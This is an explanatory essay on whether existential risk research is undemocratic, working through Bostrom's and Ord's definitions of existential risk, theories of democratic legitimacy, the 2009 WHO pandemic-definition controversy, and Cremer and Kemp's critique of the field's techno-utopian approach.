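# Is existential risk research undemocratic, and do its critics meet their own standard?

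## What existential risk studies is and what could be made democratic

Existential risk studies is the field that studies events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Its researchers try to identify such risks, estimate how likely they are and propose ways to reduce them. They usually study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes, climate change and advanced AI. The field is small, but its ideas have reached the United Nations and the British government, and since 2021 its critics have called it undemocratic. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field rests on moral views few people share and should open its judgements to everyone else. Both worked in the field at the time, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Judging whether they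 are right requires first establishing what an existential risk is, which scholars disagree about, and what would become democratic.

### How the field arose

The idea that humanity could die out is fairly recent. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* traces it to the discovery of fossils, which proved that whole species vanish, the spread of atheism, and a growing sense that humans differ little in kind from other animals. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) is an early expression of the idea. For more than a century after that, extinction might happen to people, but they couldn't cause it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, because people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom counts the test anyway because people can only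 act on their best estimate.

The field also begins roughly with that paper, in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, remarked on how little systematic work existed on the subject. Books followed from Martin Rees, Richard Posner, and Bostrom with Milan Ćirković, and in 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord summed up much of the research in *The Precipice*. Beard and Torres (2020), in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, sort the work into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist. The second grew out of longtermism and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. The third comes from contact with other disciplines, such as disaster studies. Bostrom's definitions belong to the first wave, and those of Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, to the second.

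### Three definitions

Bostrom based his 2002 definition of existential risk on a risk's scope (one person, a locality or the whole world) and its intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

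The second half of that sentence covers a lot. Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", the condition of beings transformed by technology. A shriek is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow band of what would be possible and desirable. A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom acknowledged that the scheme needs a view about value, because nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

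He revised the definition in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk now threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or else "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new classes all refer to "technological maturity", meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the book version of *Democratising Risk*, list them:

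- Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off.
- Humanity reaches it in a form that is flawed beyond repair.
- Humanity reaches it and then ruins itself before realising its full potential.

Ord's 2020 definition is shorter and doesn't mention technology. He defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", wording that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts from his book. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described potential first as the set of all the futures humanity could still bring about, and a moment later as the value of the best futures realistically open to us. These descriptions differ slightly, because someone could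 list the open futures without ranking them but would have to rank them to say which are best.

An example from Cremer and Kemp shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose humanity lives for the next billion years in a stable, fair and sustainable society where nobody dies early, but there is no major technological progress. Under the 2013 definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same general category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, because humanity levelled off before technological maturity. In 2002 it would already have counted as a crunch, provided the halt was permanent. Under a definition that covered only extinction, it would be a success.

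The answer is less certain under Ord's definition. If the people in this society could take up technology again whenever they liked, their potential would be intact, at least until the brightening sun made the Earth uninhabitable (in roughly 500 million to a billion years, on his figures). If they had permanently lost the ability, most of their potential would be gone. They might also like things as they are. Ord's catastrophes include unrecoverable dystopias, which he subdivides, according to an EA Forum entry, by whether none, some or most of the inhabitants want them. Cremer and Kemp report that one of his examples of a "desired dystopia" is a world where ideology or manipulation has corrupted people's choices so far that they renounce all further technological progress. So a majority could favour a future that the field classes as a catastrophe, and someone has to judge whether the majority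 chose freely.

In Bostrom's defence, putting two outcomes in one category doesn't make them equally bad, just as two crimes need not be equally serious. In 2002 he also thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking. The billion-year case shows what the definition implies, but it is weaker evidence of what researchers work on.

People still confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the end of a biological species and the destruction of its future potential as separate claims, and links them only by an explicit assumption. In this report, "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction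 or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, though the second half of this definition is disputed.

### The moral ideas behind the definitions

Three doctrines explain why people define existential risk by lost potential rather than by deaths. Cremer and Kemp call the outlook that combines them the "techno-utopian approach".

Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. On this view, an extra happy life adds to the total whenever and wherever it occurs, so preventing a billion such lives from starting is an enormous loss.

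Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to use technology to go beyond present human biology, towards much longer, more intelligent and happier lives. A transhumanist can regard a permanent halt to technological progress as a tragedy even if everyone stays as healthy and contented as they are today.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some important choices, we should do whatever we expect to have the best effect on the very long-run future.

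A little arithmetic shows what total utilitarianism and longtermism do together. The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. Jason Matheny's low-end estimate of the number of future people, if humanity never leaves the Earth, is $10^{16}$. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves, in expectation,

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{10}$$

lives, or ten billion, which is more than the number of people now alive. With space settlement the estimates become far larger still. Anyone who accepts every step should put tiny reductions in extinction risk ahead of almost any ordinary good deed.

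Many people don't accept every step, and Ord himself is not entirely comfortable with the argument. He told the Future of Life Institute that this kind of argument had always struck him as a bit like a trick, where you can't find the faulty step but remain unconvinced. He gives other reasons for the same concern: the harm to people alive when disaster strikes, a duty to hand on what earlier generations built, humanity's imprudence in gambling with its future, and the chance that humans are the only intelligent life in the universe. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons explain why people of many moral views should care about extinction, but don't justify strong longtermism. That seems right about the duty to earlier generations, which a society could fulfil by handing on a stable world for a billion years.

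### Five things one could democratise

"Democratise existential risk" could be a demand about who does the research, how the field defines and assesses risks, who funds the work, what advice goes to governments, or who makes the final decision. Cremer and Kemp touch on all five, often within a page or two of each other. An argument that applies to one may not apply to the others, so the rest of this report considers which of the five each argument applies to.

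One part of the field that could be made democratic is its membership. Cremer and Kemp describe a field based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose leadership is dominated by analytic moral philosophers and which does not resemble humanity in income, class, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality or religion. They grant that the same is true of many academic disciplines. Democratising the membership would mean recruiting differently. It would not involve a vote, and a recruit from Lagos or Lima would have no mandate to speak for others who live there.

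Defining and assessing risks involves both questions of fact and questions of value. Bostrom used an estimate that an object a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and a vote can't change how often that happens. Whether a billion quiet years would be a catastrophe is a question of value, and philosophers' answers have no obvious claim to count for more than anyone else's. Much of the field's work falls between the two. Ord's one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century is a claim about the world, but it relies heavily on personal judgement. So does his distinction between an existential risk and a "risk factor", a condition that makes catastrophe more likely but isn't itself a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want scholars to study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different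 kinds of society, which would make it easier to see which questions the public should have a say in. They concede that any risk analysis will still involve some value judgement.

Funding for existential risk research comes largely from a few very rich people. The Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By Cremer and Kemp's count, it had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of the AI money went to existential risk. The democratic alternative would be public funding or a public voice in choosing grants, but none of the four recommendations at the end of Cremer and Kemp's 2024 chapter is about funding.

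Cremer and Kemp think the field's influence extends beyond academia when it advises governments. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has passed policy advice from prominent existential risk scholars to the British government, and a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks. Cremer and Kemp want the field's policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider group of citizens. This is a strong demand, because most people who advise ministers, from trade unions to medical charities, don't need anyone's approval first, and ministers can ignore their advice.

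Existential risk researchers mostly do not make the final decisions about risk. One of Cremer and Kemp's own examples is the US president's authority to launch nuclear weapons alone, which is decades older than existential risk studies. Replacing every researcher in Oxford would not change it. Likewise, citizens could gain firm control over nuclear policy without the people who study nuclear war becoming any more representative.

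### Deliberation, aggregation and citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp take their account of democratic procedure from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. For her, democracy is rule by the many, who think in diverse ways and have equal power over decisions. The procedure has two parts, deliberation and aggregation.

Deliberation is an exchange of reasons before a decision. It is inclusive when people with differing views can join in on equal terms. Aggregation turns many individual preferences into one decision, with majority voting the familiar method. If a town had to decide whether to host a laboratory for dangerous viruses, its residents might deliberate by questioning virologists, hearing from the families next door to the site and arguing among themselves, and some might change their minds. Counting their votes would then aggregate their preferences into a decision.

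Aggregating preferences and deliberating about them can happen separately. A snap referendum aggregates preferences before people have had time to examine them, while a research seminar may deliberate for years without voting on anything. Academic fields work more like the seminar because they can leave disagreements between rival theories unresolved, whereas a government has to decide whether to license a laboratory.

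A citizens' assembly is meant to get careful deliberation from ordinary people without requiring millions of them to take part. Organisers choose a group by lot so that it resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. People who aren't selected have no vote, which is presumably why Cremer and Kemp want wider approval afterwards. They point to assemblies on climate change, whose members called for policy changes across many sectors and for laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of ecosystems. Governments could then choose whether to adopt any of these recommendations.

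## Theories of democratic legitimacy, and whether they reach research

Whether existential risk studies is undemocratic depends on what makes a decision legitimate and whether the field makes decisions to which that standard applies. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) distinguishes authority from legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands can create a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if the process that produced those commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. Political philosophers developed most of their theories for laws, taxes and prisons, and existential risk researchers can't tax or imprison anyone. The theories still matter here because both sides of the dispute draw on them.

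### Agreement among equals

The deliberative theory has its classic statement in Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). For Cohen, a decision is democratically legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree to it by reasoning together. He fills this out with an ideal procedure:

- It is free. The participants answer only to the results of their deliberation and to what deliberation itself requires.
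- It is reasoned. People give reasons for their proposals and expect those reasons, rather than their power, to settle the matter. Cohen takes this from Jürgen Habermas, for whom only the force of the better argument should count.
- It is equal. Anyone able to deliberate can put an issue on the agenda, argue about it and share in the decision, and differences in wealth and power don't affect anyone's chance to contribute.
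- It aims at consensus. If the participants can't find reasons that persuade everyone, they vote and the majority wins.

Cohen expects people to vote differently if they have honestly looked for reasons that others could accept. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible can't offer that wish to others as a reason. He has to argue for a level of wealth they could accept, and his wish may change as he does.

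Cohen thinks some preferences aren't autonomous even though people form them deliberately. His example is slaves who train themselves to want slavery because they have no other option. Ord's "desired dystopia", where manipulation has led people to renounce technology, raises the same problem, so existential risk scholars aren't alone in doubting some of the things people say they want. But Cohen's remedy is different, because he wants institutions in which people can form their preferences freely and doesn't have outside experts decide whose preferences are autonomous.

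No actual parliament meets these conditions. Cohen grants that his ideal and Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power, in a passage quoted by a reader in the comments on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009). Christopher King reports that critics who prefer a thinner account of democracy object that the ideal ignores people's limited knowledge and the depth of their disagreements, and that it makes actual democracies worse. King thinks it may be possible to overcome these limits. Cohen answers that institutions should copy the ideal procedure as far as they can. That is reasonable, but it makes legitimacy a matter of degree, so anyone who calls an institution undemocratic on these grounds needs to say how close to the ideal is close enough.

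The political scientist William Riker made the more technical objection that majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose a third of voters rank nuclear disarmament first, pandemic prevention second and asteroid defence third. Another third prefer pandemic prevention, then asteroid defence, then disarmament. The rest prefer asteroid defence, then disarmament, then pandemic prevention. In head-to-head votes, disarmament beats pandemic prevention, pandemic prevention beats asteroid defence, and asteroid defence beats disarmament, each by two to one. The winner depends on the order of the votes, so Riker concluded that the rules decide the outcome rather than the people. Cohen replies that the preferences that matter are those people hold after deliberating, and that it isn't clear the instability would still be serious by then. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to govern by opinion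 poll, but it doesn't show that deliberation would remove the cycles.

Cristina Lafont points out that a commitment to deliberation may not always fit with a commitment to democracy. A dozen philosophers in a seminar may deliberate very well while everyone else has no part in it.

### Equality without agreement

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree about justice itself and still need common laws. Majority voting lets them act together without pretending that they agree. It gives each person's view as much weight as possible while weighting all views equally. The losers can think the law is wrong and still accept that the winners made it fairly.

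Thomas Christiano makes a related argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). Justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, and the members must be able to see that it does. Everyone can misjudge other people's interests and is biased towards their own, so nobody can expect others to accept his judgement as final. Giving people an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all recognise. Christiano adds that a majority loses its authority if it takes the vote or the basic liberties away from some citizens, because it has stopped treating them as equals. Philosophers dispute the details of such views, but as Fabienne Peter remarks, there can't be much dispute that democratic legitimacy needs some kind of political equality.

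Estlund objects that a coin toss is fair too. It gives everyone the same zero chance of changing the outcome, and it costs much less than an election. Since nobody would accept laws made by tossing coins, he concludes that people value something besides fairness in democracy. A defender of Waldron can answer that a vote responds equally to everyone's opinion, while a coin toss ignores opinions altogether. That answer seems right, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want a procedure to respond to opinions that have no tendency to be sensible.

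Lafont (2020) argues in *A militant defence of democracy* that it would make no sense for citizens to ask courts to strike down laws passed by fair majorities if they believed a fair vote was enough. By contrast, nobody asks a court to annul an election because the winner has the wrong ideas. Theorists who base legitimacy on majority procedure alone can respond by rejecting judicial review, as Waldron largely does.

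This family of theories has an advantage over the others for critics of existential risk studies, because it doesn't require them to show that the public would judge risks better than the experts do. On these theories, everyone bound by a decision is entitled to an equal part in making it, even if they decide badly.

### Reasons others can accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. On basic questions, citizens and officials should therefore be able to offer each other reasons that don't depend on one religion or one complete moral philosophy. Rawls called this public reason.

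Most forms of utilitarianism are complete philosophies of this kind. A minister who claimed emergency powers on the ground that $10^{16}$ future lives outweigh everyone now living would be appealing to a doctrine that many reasonable citizens reject. The minister could instead point out that an engineered pandemic might kill those citizens and their children. Much of the policy that existential risk scholars want would pass Rawls's test on grounds like that, even if some scholars' own reasons for wanting it would not.

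The usual objection is that whoever decides who counts as "reasonable" decides the outcome. Estlund, who draws heavily on Rawls, replies that everyone has to draw a line somewhere, because a justification that had to satisfy everybody would give Nazis a veto. He also denies that only true beliefs should count as grounds for objection. Even if the pope could communicate directly with God, it wouldn't follow that the state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund shows that there has to be a line, but not where to draw it, and existential risk raises hard cases. For example, it isn't obvious whether Rawls's reasonable citizens include someone who thinks a painless end to humanity would be no loss.

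### Estlund's middle way

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the government should do, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know best what a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. By the same reasoning, an existential risk scholar could be right about every risk without gaining any authority from it.

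Estlund still wants decisions to be good, and he calls his view "epistemic proceduralism". In his view, democratic laws bind people because the procedure that made them tends to get things right more often than chance would, and does so better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. His model is the jury, whose verdicts bind people even when they are mistaken, but would not if juries decided at random. A jailer may not free a convict he privately thinks innocent, and neighbours may not punish someone the jury has acquitted. Similarly, people have a duty to pay a tax set by a democratic legislature even if it is somewhat higher than is just.

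This account has a gap, because most people never agreed to obey their government. Estlund fills it with what he calls normative consent. Suppose a woman who has done a lot for a friend asks him to help clear a garage under her direction, and it would be wrong for him to refuse. Estlund thinks that if he does refuse, the refusal has no effect, and he still has a duty to follow her instructions. Likewise, Estlund argues, it would be wrong to refuse to accept a decent democratic system, so citizens are under its authority whether they accept it or not. He admits that this doesn't work for property, since if someone wrongly refuses to lend a car, nobody is entitled to take it. Readers who think being ordered about is more like having a car taken than Estlund does will reject his argument.

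Estlund also relies on the conjecture that there is no undemocratic arrangement that all qualified points of view could agree would serve justice better. Some object that voters are too ignorant and selfish to do what his theory requires. He answers that a moral standard isn't wrong merely because people will probably fail to meet it. This defends the standard but doesn't show that any existing democracy meets it, and on his own theory a democracy that did no better than chance would have no authority.

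### Judging procedures by their results

Some philosophers drop the requirement of general acceptability and judge procedures by their results alone. On this purely instrumental view, people should use whatever procedure produces the most just decisions, whether or not it is democratic.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence or convicts out of spite. The defendant would have a right not to go to prison on such a verdict. Brennan argues that citizens have the same kind of right not to live under high-stakes decisions that other people make incompetently or in bad faith. He therefore takes seriously forms of epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. These include a test for voters and John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to the well informed.

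Brennan claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowledge confers such a right, so Estlund's charge of confusing experts with bosses doesn't quite apply to him. He has more trouble explaining who would write the test of political knowledge. Mill himself thought that the wiser person had a claim to more weight, but that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". Educated voters might also share the interests of the social groups they mostly come from, and the test would not correct for this.

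The instrumental view has more appeal when the stakes are high, because a bad decision about engineered viruses could cause human extinction. But Brennan's argument depends on being able to tell who is competent, and experts' competence is especially hard to prove where it would matter most, because nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against past extinctions, as weather forecasters can check their forecasts against each day's weather. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance*, a study of disaster policy, argues that deliberation can reduce the distortions in how the public perceives risk, and that putting experts in charge to avoid those distortions creates problems of practicality and legitimacy. Instrumental arguments can also favour democracy, such as Landemore's claim that diverse groups reason better.

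### Who is affected, and when

Each of these theories needs to specify who should count as equals. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can't control.

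In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin stresses that a democracy must settle who belongs in the electorate before it can decide anything democratically. The principle makes this difficult, because who is affected by a decision can depend on its outcome, which depends on who votes. If a town refuses to host a laboratory for dangerous viruses, its choice affects hardly anyone elsewhere, but if it agrees and a virus escapes, the choice could affect the whole world.

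Goodin's solution is to include everyone who could be affected by any decision the voters might make, which on most questions means nearly everyone on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this as the only coherent reading of the principle, and concludes that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list other questions that need answers, such as whether all interests count or only especially important ones. Goodin notes that some laws bind foreigners in other countries, so the alternative of giving the vote to everyone the law binds is less simple than it looks.

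The boundary problem is much easier to solve for human extinction, because extinction would kill everyone. On any reading of the principle, everyone alive has a claim to a say in whether to run a serious risk of it. That supports Cremer and Kemp on decisions about nuclear arsenals or dangerous viruses, but less so on a philosopher's choice of topic, which affects almost nobody directly.

Future people pose a harder problem for the critics. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if a right to take part rests on having interests at stake, it isn't obvious that everyone's right should be equal. On Matheny's low-end figure, future people outnumber the roughly eight billion now alive by more than a million to one. If they all counted equally, everyone alive today would be a tiny minority, and a longtermist could invoke the principle against any present majority. But future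 people can't vote, sit in an assembly or correct those who claim to speak for them.

Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that the all-affected principle survives because we can't affect people who live several generations from now. One route to this claim is Derek Parfit's observation that large policies change who meets whom and so which children are born. People born in 2400 under one policy would mostly not have existed under another, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. This would allow the electorate to consist of the present public, but it is hard to accept, since most people think that burying leaky nuclear waste would affect whoever later drank the water. If future people do have a claim, somebody has to represent them without their permission, and nobody, including existential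 risk scholars, has a special mandate to do so.

### Whether scholars need a mandate

As stated, most of these theories don't apply to scholars. Estlund's theory is about commands. Lafont argues that citizens have to settle a disagreement only when the legitimacy of coercing people is at stake, and can otherwise keep their incompatible beliefs. Rawls explicitly exempted reasoning inside universities and churches from public reason, and he considered such discussion a vital part of a free society's culture.

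Cohen's theory even gives scholars some protection. He defends free expression because people need it to find out what they want and what would be good for everyone, and he extends this defence to non-political speech. A rule requiring philosophers to get public approval before publishing a definition of existential risk would therefore violate the deliberative ideal.

Cohen's theory can still apply to research in one way. He says the conditions for fair deliberation extend to private institutions as well as public ones, because inequalities of wealth can destroy the equality that deliberation requires. The theory is therefore relevant if a few donors can pay for a great deal of argument on one side of a question, even though no donor commands anybody. The complaint is then that other people lack a hearing, and funding more research by people with other views might answer it without a vote.

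Advice to governments is a halfway case, because it coerces people only when a minister turns it into law, and the minister must then justify that law publicly. Scholars can help by making their reasons open to inspection. It doesn't follow that citizens must approve the advice before it is given, which Cremer and Kemp want them to do. Lafont's argument also applies to the method they propose, since she rejects both epistocracy and rule by people chosen by lot on the grounds that each hands power to a minority. A citizens' assembly with the final word would leave everyone outside it as powerless as a committee of professors would, so their proposal needs the wider approval they ask for.

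### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have connected research to politics more directly. Evidence rarely proves a hypothesis, so a researcher has to decide when there is enough of it. How much is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement. This is the argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner made in 1953 and Heather Douglas revived in 2000. Cairns explains in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem* that Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence to demand but not to count as evidence. For example, a company's wish that its drug were safe is no reason to believe that it is.

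Simple decision theory shows the effect. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $M$ the cost of missing a real danger and $p$ the probability that the danger is real. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)F < pM$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose a false alarm would do as much harm as eight million deaths. If the danger would kill the eight billion people now alive, the alarm is worth raising once the probability passes about one in a thousand. If the loss also includes $10^{16}$ future lives, the threshold falls below one in a billion. The disputed moral view about future people therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of more than a million, with no change in the evidence.

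Researchers can try to stay out of this by reporting probabilities and leaving it to others to act on them, as Richard Jeffrey recommended in 1956. Ord's published estimates do this, and Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study the probability of extinction separately from its ethics takes a similar approach. This helps by keeping the size of $M$ out of the estimate, but somebody still has to judge which evidence to trust and when the estimate is good enough to publish.

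### Letting the public steer science

If research contains value judgements, it matters whose values go into them. Philip Kitcher gave an influential answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and developed it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). He argues that science is well ordered when it pursues the questions that people representing all points of view would choose after experts had informed them and they had taken each other's needs seriously. He didn't want raw majority votes to set the research agenda, because uninformed voters could easily neglect work whose value they didn't recognise. On his account, nobody has to hold this deliberation, but scientists should aim at what it would recommend.

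That makes the proposal easy to adopt, but it is hard to know what an imaginary discussion would conclude, and Cairns notes that other philosophers have seriously questioned whether the proposal gives any practical guidance. This doubt is especially serious in existential risk studies. Well-informed representatives of humanity might put far more money into preventing engineered pandemics, or they might decide that malaria comes first.

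The other worry is academic freedom. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that science advances because each scientist adjusts to what the others find, and that no central authority knows enough to direct them. Freedom also protects research on subjects the public finds silly or upsetting. Bostrom complained in 2002 that hardly anyone studied existential risk, and a public agenda might have ended that neglect or prolonged it. Defenders of Kitcher can answer that research already follows somebody's priorities, usually the funder's. This is a good reply in a field with so few funders, but it is a better argument for giving the public a say in how public money is spent than for giving it a veto over what a scholar may study.

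Others have proposed practical procedures. Andrew Schroeder thinks scientists should rely on the values most widely held among the public, which they can often work out from existing data. Zeynep Pamuk suggests science courts, where a representative jury of citizens watches experts argue, questions them and then deliberates. Cairns objects that Schroeder's scientists could ignore minorities, and that inequalities in the wider world would affect how Pamuk's jurors deliberate. Rules to deal with this would have to vary between political settings. Scientists also make value judgements at every stage of research, and getting each one approved would leave them little time for their work.

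### The 2009 definition of "pandemic"

Cairns wants fewer judgements to need public input, and argues for this with an example from the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2003 the WHO described an influenza pandemic as a new virus, to which people had no immunity, causing epidemics around the world with "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". Scientists identified H1N1 swine flu in March 2009. It spread between continents within weeks, and nobody yet knew how dangerous it was. In May the WHO cut the reference to deaths and illnesses from its description. In June it declared a pandemic, which amounted to a strong recommendation that governments put their pandemic plans into action.

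The virus turned out to be mild overall. The Council of Europe later accused the WHO of changing the definition so that H1N1 would fit it, and pointed out that governments had based their plans on the older, more severe meaning. The WHO replied that it had changed only a description. The public had no part in this. The Director-General makes such decisions on the advice of an expert committee, which the Director-General also selects and which had 15 members in 2009. Delegates from the WHO's member states, which now number 194, met that May, but on pandemics they discussed only virus sharing and access to vaccines and other benefits.

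Cairns sees two judgements here. One was how much evidence of danger to require before acting against H1N1, a matter of inductive risk. The other was what should count as a pandemic at all. Cairns calls the dangers of choosing a bad category "ontic risk", a term from talks by the philosophers Andrew Buskell and Joeri Witteveen. The 2003 wording risked slow responses and the 2009 wording risked overreaction, but no amount of evidence could have shown that the older one was more correct.

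Courts keep these judgements apart. A legislature defines slander, and a jury decides whether the evidence shows that this defendant committed it. Jurors may weigh the harm of convicting an innocent person against the harm of letting a guilty one go, but they may not rewrite the law because they would like a conviction. Cairns thinks the WHO did something like rewriting the law when it changed the definition of a general term because of a sensible preference for caution about one virus. H1N1 then counted as a pandemic under the new definition.

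Cairns's remedy is for the public to control definitions and for experts to apply them. Under the WHO's 2003 definition of a pandemic, officials could not have called H1N1 one, whatever their values, so a democratically chosen definition would have limited them without a vote on each outbreak. Legislators can also choose to leave room for judgement. American law deliberately defines disability loosely so that officials can treat fairly the cases a strict rule would miss.

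Some dispute that even the definitions need public input. Hannah Hilligardt argues that experts' value judgements are legitimate when they serve the role a democratic society has given an institution, even if they go against the public's expressed views. Cairns finds this persuasive but incomplete, because it leaves out the limits legislation places on jurors. The comparison with a jury is generous to the WHO, though, because courts draw jurors from the public, let both sides test the evidence in the open and allow appeals, whereas the WHO's committee deliberated in private. If the member states had voted for the looser wording themselves, the committee would have had just as much discretion. Cairns would count their vote as a democratic choice, and leaves open whether the approach works beyond this case.

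### Whether "existential risk" is a similar case

Defining existential risk requires the same kind of judgement. No measurement could settle whether the billion quiet years Cremer and Kemp describe would be a catastrophe. Philosophers have chosen and revised the definition without consulting anyone else.

The WHO's choice was a public matter because its declaration set off a response, but no government had plans that depended on Bostrom's definition. Scholars who dislike his definition can use another, as Cremer and Kemp do, and the rival definitions can coexist for decades. Cairns's argument therefore gives the public no claim over a definition in a philosophy journal, but a strong one once a state writes the term into law. The United States Congress did that in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would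 result in human extinction and leaves out lost potential. Elected legislators could choose this narrower meaning without any change in who studies the subject.

Cairns's division of labour also works less well for existential risk than for influenza. Health officials can count infections, deaths and affected regions, so a definition that mentions them restricts what officials can declare. Extinction is a clear outcome, although its probability is a matter of judgement, but nobody knows how to observe that humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. If a parliament adopted Ord's wording, the people assessing risks under it would still have to decide which futures were worth having and how small a chance of losing them justified action.

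## The 2021 case that existential risk studies is undemocratic

Cremer and Kemp posted *Democratising Risk* online on 28 December 2021. Most of its 35 pages are about method: how the field defines, sorts and estimates risks. Democracy gets its own section only near the end. But the authors call it an antidote to many of the problems they have described by then, so their complaints about method are also premises in an argument about who should decide. They don't number the steps, which are roughly these:

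1. The most influential work on existential risk relies on the techno-utopian approach.
2. Few people hold the moral views in that approach, and the people who lead and fund the field are a small, unrepresentative group.
3. Those views affect what the field counts as a risk, which risks it puts first and what it recommends.
4. The field's recommendations influence decisions that affect everyone.
5. Measures against existential risk can do great harm, and the techno-utopian approach makes extreme measures easy to justify.
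6. When people disagree about values and nobody is sure of the answer, decisions that affect everyone should be democratic. The future is a common concern, diverse groups judge better, and ordinary citizens would block the worst proposals.
7. Therefore the field should bring in a wider range of people and views, and citizens should deliberate on its policy recommendations and approve them.

Premise 6 is about decisions, but the conclusion is also about research and advice. Premise 4 has to connect the two, so the argument depends heavily on how much influence the field has.

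### What the techno-utopian approach is

Cremer and Kemp reduce the techno-utopian mix of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism to three beliefs. The first is that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, largely because posthuman lives would be better than ours. The second is that failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, including by exceptional means.

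Matheny estimated $10^{16}$ future people by assuming that humanity stays on Earth. Bostrom estimated that if our descendants settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies and turned its matter into computers, they could run about $10^{38}$ simulated conscious beings every century. People who doubt that simulations can be conscious would estimate far fewer, and even those who accept Bostrom's number can ignore it if they see no duty to create extra happy people. The argument for putting the far future first is therefore much stronger for people who hold all three doctrines than for people who hold only one.

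Cremer and Kemp admit that many publications don't endorse every part of the approach. They call it an "ideal type" and compare it to capitalism, which differs from country to country but is still recognisable. An ideal type is a reasonable way to describe a tradition, but it makes the accusation hard to test, because a scholar who rejects one of the three doctrines can always say the criticism is about somebody else.

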